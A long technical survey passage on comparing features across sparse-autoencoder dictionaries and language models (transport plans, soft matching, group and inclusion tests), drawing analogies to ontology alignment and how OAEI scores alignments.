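Two features from different dictionaries both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family passages, the plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, which made up 54.76% of the second feature's energy. The second feature has about 1.8 times as much energy, so the first could have supplied at most 55.5% of it in any plan. These percentages could arise if the first feature is a narrower version of the second, but also if both fired on exactly the same tokens and the second fired about a third more strongly. Activation similarity would distinguish the two cases, because it is 1 for proportional activations and about 0.75 if the first feature matches the second on only 55% of the second's energy.

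Suvorikova and colleagues then repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features. They divided the features into three groups by energy. The strongest group held about half the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest held about a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. The strongest group contained between 2 and 16 features, often for punctuation and function words, so most features in these dictionaries have very little energy.

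An auditor looking for rare behavior can miss it in the total cost, because a feature with 0.01% of a dictionary's energy adds at most 0.0002 to that total, even if the other dictionary has nothing like it. The auditor therefore needs to look at each feature's average cost before energy weighting. The weights also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the average cost was 2.6% higher on family passages than on animal passages, and changes in the weights explained 64% of this difference. With ten seeds for each of the larger models at a width of 3,072, the researchers found no clear difference between the topics.

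The allocations also depend on regularization. To make the plan unique and easier to compute, Suvorikova and colleagues add a penalty of strength ε that favors spreading energy over many partners. They checked its effect by comparing each TinyStories-1M dictionary with itself, where all the energy should stay in place, and by calculating the effective number of partners per feature across seeds. A feature whose energy is split equally among four partners has an effective number of four.

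| ε | Energy that stays in place in a self-comparison | Effective partners per feature across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 39.3 |

At ε = 0.30, the average feature appears to have 24 partners out of a possible 64. Most of this spread comes from the penalty, though an auditor might mistake it for extensive splitting. The right ε also varies between models. At ε = 0.10, TinyStories-1M passed the self-comparison almost perfectly, but Pythia's dictionaries kept less than 30% of their energy in place. An allocation from such a plan is weak evidence of which features correspond.

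All these comparisons used dictionaries of equal width for the same model. They show how transport behaves when seeds differ, but they don't test whether it recovers splits between real dictionaries of different widths. The evidence that it does is still the proof about ideal splits.

### From one model to two

For two models, activation costs are the most practical, provided the auditor computes them at points in the text where both models finish a token. Each dictionary's weights (the marginals) add up to 1, so the plan has to match all the energy in both. If a new model devotes 5% of its energy to a concept that the old model lacks, the plan must still match that 5% to old features. A variant called unbalanced transport can leave some energy unmatched, at a penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues extended one of their stability proofs to this variant, but the auditor would still have to choose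 the penalty, which determines how poor a match must be before the plan leaves that energy unmatched.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced soft matching, a simpler form of transport for comparing separate networks that gives every unit in a network the same weight. For two networks or dictionaries of equal size, the result is the same as one-to-one assignment, so the base64 split would again produce two orphans. If each of 1,000 features split into three, giving 3,000, soft matching could divide every broad feature equally among its parts. But equal weights don't fit a dictionary in which only some features split. Weighting features by energy handles this case because the energies of the parts in an ideal split add up to the energy of the broad feature.

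Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, used soft matching to compare image networks trained from different seeds. They first showed that mixed units lower the score even when two networks represent the same things. If a unit in one network mixes *n* features equally and each unit in the other represents one feature, their correlation is 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features. A feature that splits into three equal parts gives the same correlation, so the score alone can't distinguish mixing from splitting.

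To test this, they trained pairs of small artificial networks to store up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Replacing neurons with dictionary features raised the soft-matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, which had fewer features in common. In the image network ResNet50, dictionary features raised the score at a deep layer and lowered it at an intermediate one. In a vision transformer, they raised it at both layers tested. Dictionaries can therefore reveal similarities between separately trained networks that comparing neurons misses. However, the dictionaries in each comparison were equally wide, except for a few inactive features that the researchers removed, so soft matching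 could almost never match one feature to several.

Cao and colleagues instead use optimal transport to measure the distance between two features. They represent each feature by the activation vectors of the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Two features can therefore be close even if they never fire on the same token, as with one feature for letters in base64 and another for digits. To compare features from different layers, they take both sets of vectors from the same layer, at the tokens where each feature fires.

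Cao and colleagues had a language model judge from descriptions whether 100 matched pairs had similar meanings. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it judged 59% of their method's pairs similar, compared with 20% for a method based on the cosine similarity of directions. For adjacent layers of GPT-2, the figures were 68% and 66%. Substituting the matched features into the model being studied changed its prediction loss by almost the same amount for both methods, so the advantage is mainly in how similar the descriptions are. The matching rule still chooses only one nearest partner for each feature. When a feature splits into several, the distances would be more useful for proposing a group of candidates than for choosing among them.

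### Testing a group

Matching groups of units is an old idea. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched neurons one-to-one across separately trained networks. They also looked for one-to-many matches by predicting a neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and for many-to-many matches by clustering.

An auditor can test a proposed group by adding up its members' activations and comparing the sum with the broad feature. In the base64 example, the letter feature alone has a similarity of 0.71 to the broad feature. Adding the digit feature raises the similarity to 0.89, and adding the ASCII feature raises it to 1. Adding an irrelevant fourth feature would lower it to 0.95 if that feature had a tenth as much energy as the broad feature and were active only on other inputs, so a larger group doesn't automatically score higher. Features from different models may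 have different activation scales, so the auditor would also have to fit a weight for each member.

The same test works for absorption. The new "starts with S" feature has a similarity of 0.97 with the old one, and adding the new "short" feature with the right weight raises it to 1. This gain is so small that a search for better-matching groups could easily miss it. Distinguishing splitting from composition still requires comparing directions, because in this test the activations of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" also add up to a perfect match for "blue".

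Some features can be matched only by comparing a group from one dictionary with a group from the other. For the earlier word with six equally common contexts, one dictionary might have features for contexts 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while another has features for 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Neither dictionary is finer, and no feature in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. But together, the three features in each dictionary cover the same six contexts.

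Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other training runs, but some almost never did. The directions of these unstable features were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space, with an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable features. This part was largely the same from run to run, which suggests that the dictionaries divided it in different ways.

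This is weaker than a match between two small groups. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so showing that a large set of features can together account for an unmatched one is not enough unless the set does much better than chance.

### Partners found by chance

The most serious objection to many-to-many matching is that it can always find a match. If an auditor can combine any of 16,384 features with any weights, the combination can reproduce almost any pattern of activations on 10,000 tokens, including random noise. A new feature would then appear to have existed in the old model.

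The first safeguard is to choose the group on one set of documents and test it on another. A group that matches only by chance should fail on the new documents. Suvorikova and colleagues tested individual features this way, selecting those that contributed most to the difference between topics on half of the documents and measuring their contributions on the rest. The auditor should also limit the group's size in advance, because three hundred features are much more likely to produce a match by chance than three.

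A second safeguard is to measure how good a match the same search finds by chance. Bangachev and colleagues shuffled the inputs to one model and repeated their one-to-one search, and an auditor could do the same for groups. The repeated search must be allowed to choose new groups of the same size, or it would underestimate how well groups can match by chance. Replacing each member of a group with a random feature that fires equally often would show whether the match depends on those particular members. As another control, Longon and colleagues compared their trained dictionaries with randomly initialized ones of the same design, to check that having more sparse units was not enough to raise the score.

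Like single features, groups need a baseline from dictionaries of the same model. For example, groups from a second dictionary of the new model might reproduce a feature with a similarity of 0.9, while groups from the old model reach 0.5 and shuffled groups reach 0.45. In that case, the old model's apparent match is probably spurious.

None of this helps if the text contains too few relevant examples. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, one influential type of document made up 0.5% of the documents. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained none of that type, and in all 145 the confidence intervals missed at least one correct value. An auditor checking for a rare trigger phrase would need to include texts that contain it.

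Even a group that passes on new text may fire on the same inputs as the broad feature but affect its model's output differently. To check this, the auditor can remove the whole group from one model and the broad feature from the other, then compare how their outputs change. Removing the narrow base64 features one at a time wouldn't be enough, because each affects only its own share of the inputs.

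## Equivalence, inclusion and overlap in ontology alignment

A similarity score doesn't show whether one feature includes another or the two only overlap. Ontology researchers avoid this ambiguity by recording the relation between two concepts separately from their confidence in it.

### The parts of a correspondence

Osman, Pileggi and Ben Yahia (2023), in *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching*, define a correspondence as a list of four items:

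$$\langle e_1,\; e_2,\; r,\; n \rangle$$

A correspondence links two entities, one from each ontology, with a relation *r* and a confidence *n* between 0 and 1. The matcher, the software that proposes correspondences, assigns the confidence. A confidence of 0.9 for "every accepted paper is a paper" means that the matcher rates the whole statement as probably correct, not that 90% of accepted papers are papers. But Osman and colleagues note that for equivalence, the confidence reflects the similarity score, so this distinction is often lost in practice.

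The table defines the main relations, with examples from cmt, ekaw and confOf, three published ontologies about organizing academic conferences.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same things fall under both | "Paper" in ekaw and "Paper" in cmt |
| Inclusion of the first in the second | Everything under the first also falls under the second | "Accepted paper" in ekaw and "Paper" in cmt |
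| Inclusion of the second in the first | Everything under the second also falls under the first | "Author of" in ekaw, which also covers reviews, and "write paper" in cmt |
| Overlap | Some things fall under both, but neither includes the other | People who write papers in cmt and people who review them in confOf |
| Disjointness | Nothing falls under both | "Write paper" in cmt and "reviews" in confOf, since nobody may review their own paper |

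The last two rows use the same properties, but one compares sets of people and the other compares sets of person-paper pairs. Many people both write and review papers, so the sets of people overlap. But no one can review a paper they wrote, so the sets of pairs are disjoint.

In all these examples, each side is a single entity or close to one. Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and Trojahn, in *Automatic evaluation of complex alignments*, call a correspondence complex if at least one side combines entities or transforms their values. For example, ekaw has a class for accepted papers and cmt does not, but cmt records the decision on each paper. The two can still be equivalent:

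$$\text{ekaw:AcceptedPaper} \;\equiv\; \exists\,\text{cmt:hasDecision}.\,\text{cmt:Acceptance}$$

The right-hand side describes everything that has at least one decision of the type "acceptance". Other complex correspondences use a union, as when "graduate student" in one ontology equals "PhD student or master's student" in another. Biomedical ontologies often combine several qualities into one class. For example, the class "abnormal basophil morphology" in the Human Phenotype Ontology combines "basophil" (a kind of white blood cell) from an ontology of cells with "abnormal" and "morphology" from an ontology of qualities.

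These constructions correspond to two of the processes that change feature dictionaries. A broad feature that splits is the union of its parts, and a composed feature such as "blue square" is the intersection of "blue" and "square".

An inclusion correspondence is often true but incomplete. Silva, Faria and Pesquita, in *Complex multi-ontology alignment through geometric operations on language embeddings*, give the example of one ontology that has a class for predators and another that has only a class for animals and a property for hunting. A simple correspondence can classify predators as a kind of animal, while a complex one can define them as exactly the animals that hunt other animals.

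### Why most matchers look for one-to-one equivalences

Ontologies can differ greatly in granularity. *PARIS* (Suchanek, Abiteboul and Senellart, 2011) aligned two general-purpose ontologies that both draw on Wikipedia. YAGO had 292,206 classes and DBpedia had 318, although each described between two and three million things. A one-to-one alignment would have left at least 99.8% of YAGO's classes unmatched. Suchanek and colleagues looked for inclusion instead, and matched about 137,000 YAGO classes to DBpedia classes.

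Smaller ontologies on a single subject also differ. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which tests matchers every year, reports the number of correspondences in its test sets in *Complex track* (2025). The experts who aligned three conference ontologies recorded 78 one-to-one and 79 one-to-many correspondences. All 15,627 correspondences in the biomedical set are one-to-many.

Even so, most matchers look only for pairs of equivalent entities, and some make this a strict rule. In Jiang, Lowd and Dou (2015), *Ontology Matching with Knowledge Rules*, the rule is

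$$\text{match}(a,a') \wedge \text{match}(a,a'') \;\Rightarrow\; a' = a''$$

If *a* matches both *a′* and *a″*, then *a′* and *a″* must be the same entity, however strong the evidence for each match. Applied to the base64 features, this rule would leave the same two features unmatched as the Hungarian algorithm does. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding complex concepts to the list of possible partners. "Graduate student" can then match the union of "PhD student" and "master's student", which counts as a single item.

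Deciding which unions to list is difficult. The cmt ontology has 36 classes and ekaw has 78, which gives 2,808 possible pairs. If each cmt class could also match a union of two or three ekaw classes, there would be about 2.8 million possible matches, before counting intersections or properties. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider only the complex concepts that already appear in the ontologies' statements or in rules about the subject.

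A similarity score also can't determine which relation holds between two entities. Qiang, Wang and Taylor acknowledge this about their own matcher, which is built on language models, in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*. When two entities are very similar, the matcher could propose equivalence or inclusion in either direction, but it has no way to choose. Sousa, Lima and Trojahn make a similar point about complex correspondences in *Results of CMatch in OAEI 2025*. An embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, may show that "full name" is close to "first name" and "last name", but it doesn't show that joining the two strings produces the full name.

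These limits affect even small ontologies. Al-Feel, Schafermeier and Paschke (2013), in *An Inter-lingual Reference Approach For Multi-Lingual Ontology Matching*, tried to align the ontologies of two universities and found that none of the matchers they studied could relate several concepts to one.

### Finding inclusion from shared instances

The most direct way to find inclusion is to compare the things that fall under each class, which ontology researchers call its instances. This is also the closest counterpart to running two models on the same text. Parundekar, Knoblock and Ambite, in *Linking and Building Ontologies of Linked Data*, used this method to align DBpedia with several other sources, including GeoNames, a database of places. It has five steps:

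1. Keep only the instances that existing links identify as the same thing. For GeoNames and DBpedia, this left about 71,000 places.
2. List the classes to compare. GeoNames puts every place in a single class, so Parundekar and colleagues built further classes from the values of its properties, such as all places with the code for "mountain".
3. For a class *A* in one source and a class *B* in the other, follow the links from the members of *A* and count how many lead to members of *B*.
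4. Divide this count by the number of linked instances in *A*, then by the number in *B*.
5. Use the two shares to choose a relation, as in the table below.

| Share of *A* that is in *B* | Share of *B* that is in *A* | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90 | At least 0.90 | Equivalence |
| At least 0.90 | Between 0.01 and 0.90 | *B* includes *A* |
| Between 0.01 and 0.90 | At least 0.90 | *A* includes *B* |
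| At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 | Disjointness |
| Between 0.01 and 0.90 | Between 0.01 and 0.90 | Not enough support for any of these |

The definitions would require shares of exactly 0 or 1, but the cutoffs are looser because real data contain mistakes. The method also ignores any pair of classes with fewer than ten instances in common.

For mountains, the count in step 3 was 1,728. About 97% of the GeoNames mountains were mountains in DBpedia, but only 78% of the DBpedia mountains were mountains in GeoNames. The DBpedia class therefore includes the GeoNames one. Parundekar and colleagues looked at the places that didn't match and found that the difference arose because GeoNames has separate codes for peaks and hills, whereas in DBpedia they are all mountains.

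The result depends on which instances the sources share. The same method found that "school" in GeoNames was equivalent to "educational institution" in DBpedia, although a university is also an educational institution. The linked data evidently contained few institutions of other kinds. The method also found that "school in the United States" was equivalent to "educational institution", because only three of the linked schools were outside the country. Thiéblin and colleagues construct an extreme case with three papers, all accepted, so that "paper" and "accepted paper" appear to be the same concept. An auditor who compares features on text where every base64 string encodes ASCII would make the same mistake with a feature for base64 and a feature for base64-encoded ASCII.

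If no one has linked the instances, a matcher has to estimate which ones are the same. Suchanek and colleagues include this uncertainty in the share itself. Their score for the inclusion of class *c* in class *c′* is

$$\Pr(c \subseteq c') = \frac{1}{\#c}\sum_{x \in c}\Big(1-\prod_{y \in c'}\big(1-\Pr(x\equiv y)\big)\Big)$$

where #*c* is the number of instances of *c*. The term in large brackets is the estimated probability that *x* has at least one counterpart in *c′*. Suppose *c* has two instances. One certainly has a counterpart in *c′*, and the other has two possible counterparts, each with a probability of 0.5. The terms are 1 and 0.75, so the score is about 0.88.

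A low score can result from which instances the ontologies include rather than from a relation between the concepts. For example, this method estimated that 12% of the people convicted of murder in Utah were soccer players. Suchanek and colleagues attribute such results partly to biases in which people the ontologies cover, and note that the errors disappear at higher scores.

### Searching for complex correspondences

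Matchers without shared instances usually start from names and structure. To match "accepted paper", Jiang and colleagues use a pattern from earlier work and look for a class with a similar name, such as "acceptance", that is the value of a property of papers. They also use rules about the subject matter, which can help when the names differ. For example, another ontology, called conference, has no single property for writing a paper, and expresses it as "contributes", limited to contributions that undergo review. Both conference and cmt imply that nobody reviews their own paper, and this shared rule raises the score of the correct match.

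*CANARD* describes a matcher that narrows its search to what the user needs the alignment for. The user expresses this need as a query for the first ontology, such as "Which papers were accepted?". The matcher takes a few of the answers, finds the same papers in the second ontology and examines the facts recorded about them. One paper might have a decision of the type "acceptance". Since "acceptance" resembles "accepted" in the query, the matcher generalizes from this example and proposes "papers with a decision of the type acceptance" as the counterpart.

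The matcher can then check each proposal for counter-examples. Suppose the proposal is "paper", which covers four papers that both ontologies contain. If the first ontology lists only two of them as accepted, half of the instances are counter-examples, and the matcher halves the proposal's score. The fraction of counter-examples is 1 minus one of the two shares from the instance method. The check does not use the other share, so it penalizes proposals that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. "Papers with a strong acceptance" would have no counter-examples, although it leaves out most accepted papers.

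The method needs at least one shared instance for every query, but using more doesn't always help, because a larger search finds more matches by chance, as with groups of features. With 100 example answers instead of 10, the matcher matched "person" in one ontology to everyone with the last name "Benson" in another, because the two words look alike.

Silva and colleagues developed a method for ontologies that share no instances because they describe different kinds of things, such as cells and symptoms. A language model turns the name of each class into an embedding. The method finds the target class whose embedding is closest to that of the source class, subtracts the target embedding from the source embedding, and searches again with the remainder. It stops when the best cosine similarity falls below a cutoff.

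Suppose the embedding of "abnormal basophil morphology" were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of length one, for "abnormal", "basophil" and "morphology". Its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.58. After the method subtracts one vector, the remainder's similarity with each of the other two rises to 0.71, and after it subtracts a second, the similarity with the last rises to 1. An auditor could search for the parts of a composed feature in the same way if all the directions are in one activation space. But the method returns only a set of classes, so a person still has to decide whether to combine them as a union, an intersection or something else.

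Language models can write the whole expression. Sousa and colleagues' matcher, CMatch, divides the source ontology into modules around its most central entities and uses embeddings to find related parts of the target ontology. It then gives a language model each module, the related parts and examples of complex correspondences, and the model writes new correspondences in a standard format. The modules keep the prompts short, but CMatch misses any correspondence whose entities fall outside them, and it found only a small share of the correct correspondences.

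Other matchers use language models mainly for simpler correspondences. Silva and colleagues report that Matcha-DL compares embeddings of class names and combines the result with ordinary string matching. Qiang and colleagues' Agent-OM uses language models to retrieve and compare information about each entity, but still concentrates on one-to-one equivalence. Language models also make logical mistakes about inclusion. Qiang and colleagues warn that a small Llama model may treat "A is a subclass of B" and "B is a subclass of A" as a contradiction, when together they mean that A and B are equivalent.

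### Testing features for inclusion

Since features have no names or properties to search, the instance method is the easiest to apply to them. An auditor runs both models on the same text and treats the tokens on which a feature fires as its instances. If features *i* and *k* fire on $N_i$ and $N_k$ tokens, and both fire on $N_{ik}$ of them, the two shares are

$$P(i \mid k) = \frac{N_{ik}}{N_k}, \qquad P(k \mid i) = \frac{N_{ik}}{N_i}$$

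Suppose an old model's feature for words that start with S fires on 10,000 tokens, a new model's feature for "short" fires on 2,000, and both fire on 1,900 of the same tokens. The broad feature fires on 95% of the narrow feature's tokens, but the narrow feature fires on only 19% of the broad feature's tokens. Under the cutoffs that Parundekar and colleagues used, "starts with S" includes "short".

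Activation similarity would hide this. For features that are either on or off, it equals the geometric mean of the two shares:

$$s_{\text{act}}(i,k) = \frac{N_{ik}}{\sqrt{N_i N_k}} = \sqrt{P(i \mid k)\,P(k \mid i)}$$

Here the similarity is about 0.42, too low to count as a match. Two features that each fire on 4,472 tokens and share 1,900 of them have the same similarity, but each fires on only 42% of the other's tokens, so they overlap and neither includes the other. A high similarity can be just as misleading. The two classes of mountains would score 0.87, and a tool with a cutoff of 0.7 would report them as the same.

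The auditor also has to compare each share with the share expected by chance. In a text of a million tokens, a feature that fires on 10,000 of them would fire on about 1% of any unrelated feature's tokens, so a share of 95% is strong evidence of a relation. But a feature that fires on 95% of all tokens would appear to include almost every other feature.

Inclusion can then help identify unions and intersections. If the old base64 feature includes three new features, and 9,600 of its 10,000 tokens activate at least one of them, the old feature is approximately the union of the three. The auditor can read the remaining 400 tokens to see what the new features leave out. "Blue square" is approximately the intersection of "blue" and "square" because both include it and it fires on nearly all the tokens where they both fire.

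The test works better between dictionaries than within one, because Dorrell's result implies that inclusion between two features of the same dictionary should be rare.

### Correcting for absorption

Absorption can make inclusion look like disjointness. Suppose the old dictionary also has a feature for "short", which has absorbed the information about the first letter. The old "starts with S" feature then no longer fires on 1,800 of the 1,900 tokens it shared with the new "short" feature. It now fires on 8,200 tokens, of which only 100 are shared. The shared tokens fall from 0.95 to 0.05 of the new "short" feature's tokens, and from 0.19 to about 0.01 of the "starts with S" feature's tokens. The two features therefore look nearly disjoint, although every "short" still starts with S and the old model still represents this.

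Adding the old "short" feature to the broad one and testing them as a group would prove nothing about the letter S. The group would fire on nearly all of the new feature's tokens, but so would a group that combined the old "short" feature with a feature for French text.

A better remedy is to replace the broad feature with a linear probe for the broad concept, trained on the old model's activations. If the probe classifies the original 10,000 tokens as S words, including 1,900 of the new feature's tokens, the shares return to 0.95 and 0.19. The probe's training labels must come from outside the dictionary. If the auditor labeled tokens by whether the broad feature fires, "short" would be labeled as not starting with S, and the probe would learn that error.

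Labels are harder to obtain for a concept without a precise definition than for spelling. Without them, the auditor can look for old features that fire on the missing tokens and check whether their directions contain part of the broad feature's direction. The old "short" feature would pass this check because it absorbed letter information, but an ordinary "short" feature added to a French feature would not. The evidence is stronger if removing that part of the direction also changes the model's answers about the first letter, as it did in Chanin and colleagues' experiment.

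### Where the analogy fails

Unlike class membership, a feature's activation varies in strength, so the counts depend on the threshold for firing. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, a partly absorbed feature still fired at 0.22 of its usual strength. Such a feature would include the narrow one at a threshold of zero, but the two would look disjoint at a threshold of half its usual strength. The auditor should repeat the test at several thresholds and treat a relation that changes between them as a sign of partial absorption.

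Ontologies also contain axioms, which are formal statements about how their classes are related. Jiang and colleagues use them to reject impossible alignments. If every *a* is a *b* in one ontology, and *a′* and *b′* share no members in the other, then *a* can't match *a′* while *b* matches *b′*. Feature dictionaries have no axioms to check a match against, so wrong matches are harder to detect.

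Inclusion between features is only a frequency, so an auditor has to test each pair directly instead of inferring one inclusion from others. In logic, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Frequencies don't combine this way. Suppose feature A fires on 100 tokens, 90 of which also activate B, and B fires on 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of which also activate C. All 90 could be among the 1,000 tokens where B fires without C, so A and C might never fire together.

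Features also lack assigned names, which most ontology matchers depend on. Matching features by their descriptions would repeat any mistakes in those descriptions, and a search over thousands of them could easily produce false matches like "person" and "Benson".

The most important difference is that in ontology alignment, each source classifies its instances, such as a mountain that appears in both, separately from the method that compares them. Two models can read the same text, but nobody has stated which tokens belong to each feature's concept, so the only record of membership is whether the feature fires. Parundekar and colleagues assume that an instance missing from a class doesn't belong there, but acknowledge that it may have been omitted. Someone can look up a mountain and correct its record. When a feature fails to fire on "short", however, its activations alone can't show whether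 the word lies outside the concept or another feature has absorbed it.

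## How ontology alignments have been scored

Ontology researchers can check a proposed match against a reference alignment, a list of correct matches that experts usually compile by hand. Nobody has such a list for the features of two models. Even with a reference alignment, scoring is difficult when one class corresponds to several, and researchers have revised their scoring methods repeatedly since 2004.

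### Precision and recall

Two separate contests for matching systems took place in 2004. Since 2005, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run a single campaign. Its 2025 edition had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, 2025).

The organizers compare a system's alignment *A* with the reference alignment *R*. Precision is the share of the system's correspondences that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the system found:

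$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the same F1 that Chanin and colleagues used for their probes. A correspondence counts as correct only if both entities and the relation between them exactly match those in the reference.

Suppose experts align the two hospital vocabularies from the earlier example by equating diabetes with the union of its three types. A matcher returns three correspondences, each placing one type under diabetes. All three are true, but none is identical to the reference, so precision and recall are both zero, as they would be for a matcher that equated diabetes with broken bones.

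As early as 2005, alignments that were not one-to-one worsened the results so much that OAEI changed how it computed the scores.

Exact scoring works better when the reference contains only one-to-one equivalences, as in the anatomy track, which aligns a mouse ontology of 2,744 classes with a human one of 3,304. OAEI (2025) removes all relations except equivalence from the systems' output before scoring, so proposing an inclusion does not affect a system's score. The best system in 2025, Matcha, had an F-measure of 0.941. *Evaluating Ontology Matching Systems on Large, Multilingual and Real-world Test Cases* (Meilicke, Šváb-Zamazal and colleagues, 2012) reports that the best system in an extra campaign had already reached 0.917.

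Many of these matches are easy. A baseline that only pairs classes with identical names, after minor normalization, has an F-measure of 0.766. It finds about 943 of the roughly 1,516 correspondences that the published figures imply. The organizers therefore also report "recall+", which counts only correspondences between classes with different names:

| System | F-measure | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|
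| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.82 |
| LogMapLt | 0.828 | 0.288 |
| Identical names only | 0.766 | 0.000 |

By F-measure, LogMapLt seems fairly close to Matcha, but it finds only about a third as many of the difficult correspondences.

### Partial credit for near misses

*Relaxed Precision and Recall for Ontology Matching* (Ehrig and Euzenat, 2005) proposed giving partial credit for nearly correct matches. In its example, the reference matches "car" with "automobile". One system matches "car" with "Porsche" and makes other small mistakes, while another matches "boat" with "Porsche" and "owner" with "Volkswagen". Both systems have a standard precision and recall of 0.2.

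Their method pairs each correspondence in the system's output with at most one in the reference, so as to maximize total credit. It then replaces the number of exact matches, $|A \cap R|$, with that total. Each pair's credit is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how close the entities, the relations and the confidences are. In the simplest version, a class has a closeness of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its direct subclasses and superclasses, and 0 to anything else. The better system's scores rise to 0.4, while the other's remain at 0.2.

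Another version uses different weights for precision and recall. If "car" is matched to "Porsche", a search for cars will return only cars but miss most of them, so the match earns full credit for precision and half for recall. The weights are reversed for a match that is too broad. This separates matches that are too narrow from those that are too broad, which a single partial score would treat alike. However, Ehrig and Euzenat set the weights by hand and tested them on only one small example.

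Partial credit raises the scores only slightly in the diabetes case. Suppose the union counts as a direct superclass of each type. An inclusion for type 1 diabetes then scores 0.5 for the entities and 0.5 for the relation, which multiply to 0.25. The reference has only one entry, so only one of the three inclusions can earn credit. Precision is therefore 0.25/3, or about 0.08, and recall is 0.25. If every inclusion could count toward the same entry, enough overlapping answers could push recall above 1.

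### Credit for what follows logically

Two alignments can also have the same meaning without sharing all their entries. To account for this, Euzenat, in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation*, replaced identity with logical consequence. Let Cn(*A*) be the set of all correspondences that follow from the alignment *A* and the two ontologies. The semantic scores are

$$P_{\text{sem}} = \frac{|A \cap \mathrm{Cn}(R)|}{|A|}, \qquad R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{|\mathrm{Cn}(A) \cap R|}{|R|}$$

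Semantic precision is the share of the system's correspondences that follow from the reference. Semantic recall is the share of the reference that follows from the system's output. Both scores count only stated correspondences because the full sets of consequences, Cn(*A*) and Cn(*R*), can be infinite, which would leave the scores undefined.

*Description of alignment evaluation and benchmarking results* (Shvaiko, Euzenat and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the benefit of semantic scoring with an example. The reference alignment contains two equivalences and two inclusions. A system returns the same two inclusions but writes each equivalence as a pair of inclusions, one in each direction. Only two of its six correspondences are identical to reference entries, so its exact precision is 0.33 and its exact recall is 0.5. Its semantic precision and recall are both 1, because the two alignments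 are logically equivalent.

In the diabetes case, each of the three inclusions follows from the reference, so semantic precision is 1. Recall depends on how the experts wrote the reference:

| Form of the reference | Exact precision | Exact recall | Semantic precision | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One equivalence between diabetes and the union | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two inclusions, one in each direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
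| One inclusion for each type, and one of diabetes in the union | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

All three references have the same meaning. The system's output implies that the union falls under diabetes, but not that diabetes falls under the union, since there might be a fourth type. If the reference is a single equivalence, the whole entry counts as missed because half of it is absent. If the reference lists the inclusions separately, the system gets credit for the half it found. The semantic scores therefore still depend on how the reference is written, though not on how the system's output is written.

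Semantic precision and recall also don't reflect some differences in quality. In another example from Shvaiko and colleagues, one alignment places the electronics department under the correct branch of a company, and a second places it only under "worker", a much broader class. Both have a semantic precision of 1 and a semantic recall of 0.5, although the first is more informative. Partial credit by distance gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

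Exmo's *Ontology matching*, a page by the research group that developed these measures, acknowledges that they "can still be cheated". Under their definitions, a contradictory alignment implies every possible correspondence, so its semantic recall is 1. Adding redundant correspondences can also raise precision. For example, a system that returns ten wrong correspondences and one correct one, an equivalence between two ontologies' classes for lung disease, has a precision of 0.09. If it also correctly places 30 specific lung diseases from one ontology under the other's class for lung disease, its precision rises to 0.76, even though the added correspondences all follow from the equivalence.

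Shvaiko and colleagues suggest reporting independence, the share of correspondences that do not follow from the others. If the wrong correspondences are independent, padding would lower this share from 1 to 0.27. *On fixing semantic alignment evaluation measures* (David and Euzenat, 2008) proposes repairing semantic measures by combining their scores with partial credit, or by limiting the set of possible correspondences so that the full sets of consequences become finite.

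### Incomplete and disputed references

All these scores assume that the reference is complete and correct, but for large ontologies it is often incomplete. The knowledge graph track, for example, takes its reference for individual things from links between fan wikis about subjects such as Star Trek. The organizers ignore any match for something that has no entry in the reference. If it has an entry, they count any other match for it as an error, because they assume that each wiki represents a concept only once.

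To make this assumption hold, they drop every link from a page that points to more than one concept in the other wiki. This removes mistaken links but also genuine one-to-many correspondences. A feature reference built the same way would either omit base64 or list only one of the three narrow features, in which case matches to the other two would count as errors.

Some reference alignments also record that an entity has no counterpart. A new OAEI (2026) track on defence and intelligence ontologies gives systems a list of candidates for each entity and lets them answer that none is right. An auditor's tool needs the same option for features that exist in only one model.

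Experts may also disagree about whether a correspondence is correct. For the conference track, a group of people voted on each correspondence in an existing reference, and the share who agreed became its confidence. OAEI (2025) uses these votes in a discrete version, which keeps only correspondences with at least 50% support, and a continuous version, which gives more weight to those with more support. In the continuous version, if 85% of people accept a correspondence and a system gives it a confidence of 0.40, it counts as 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 of a correct answer and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 of a missed one.

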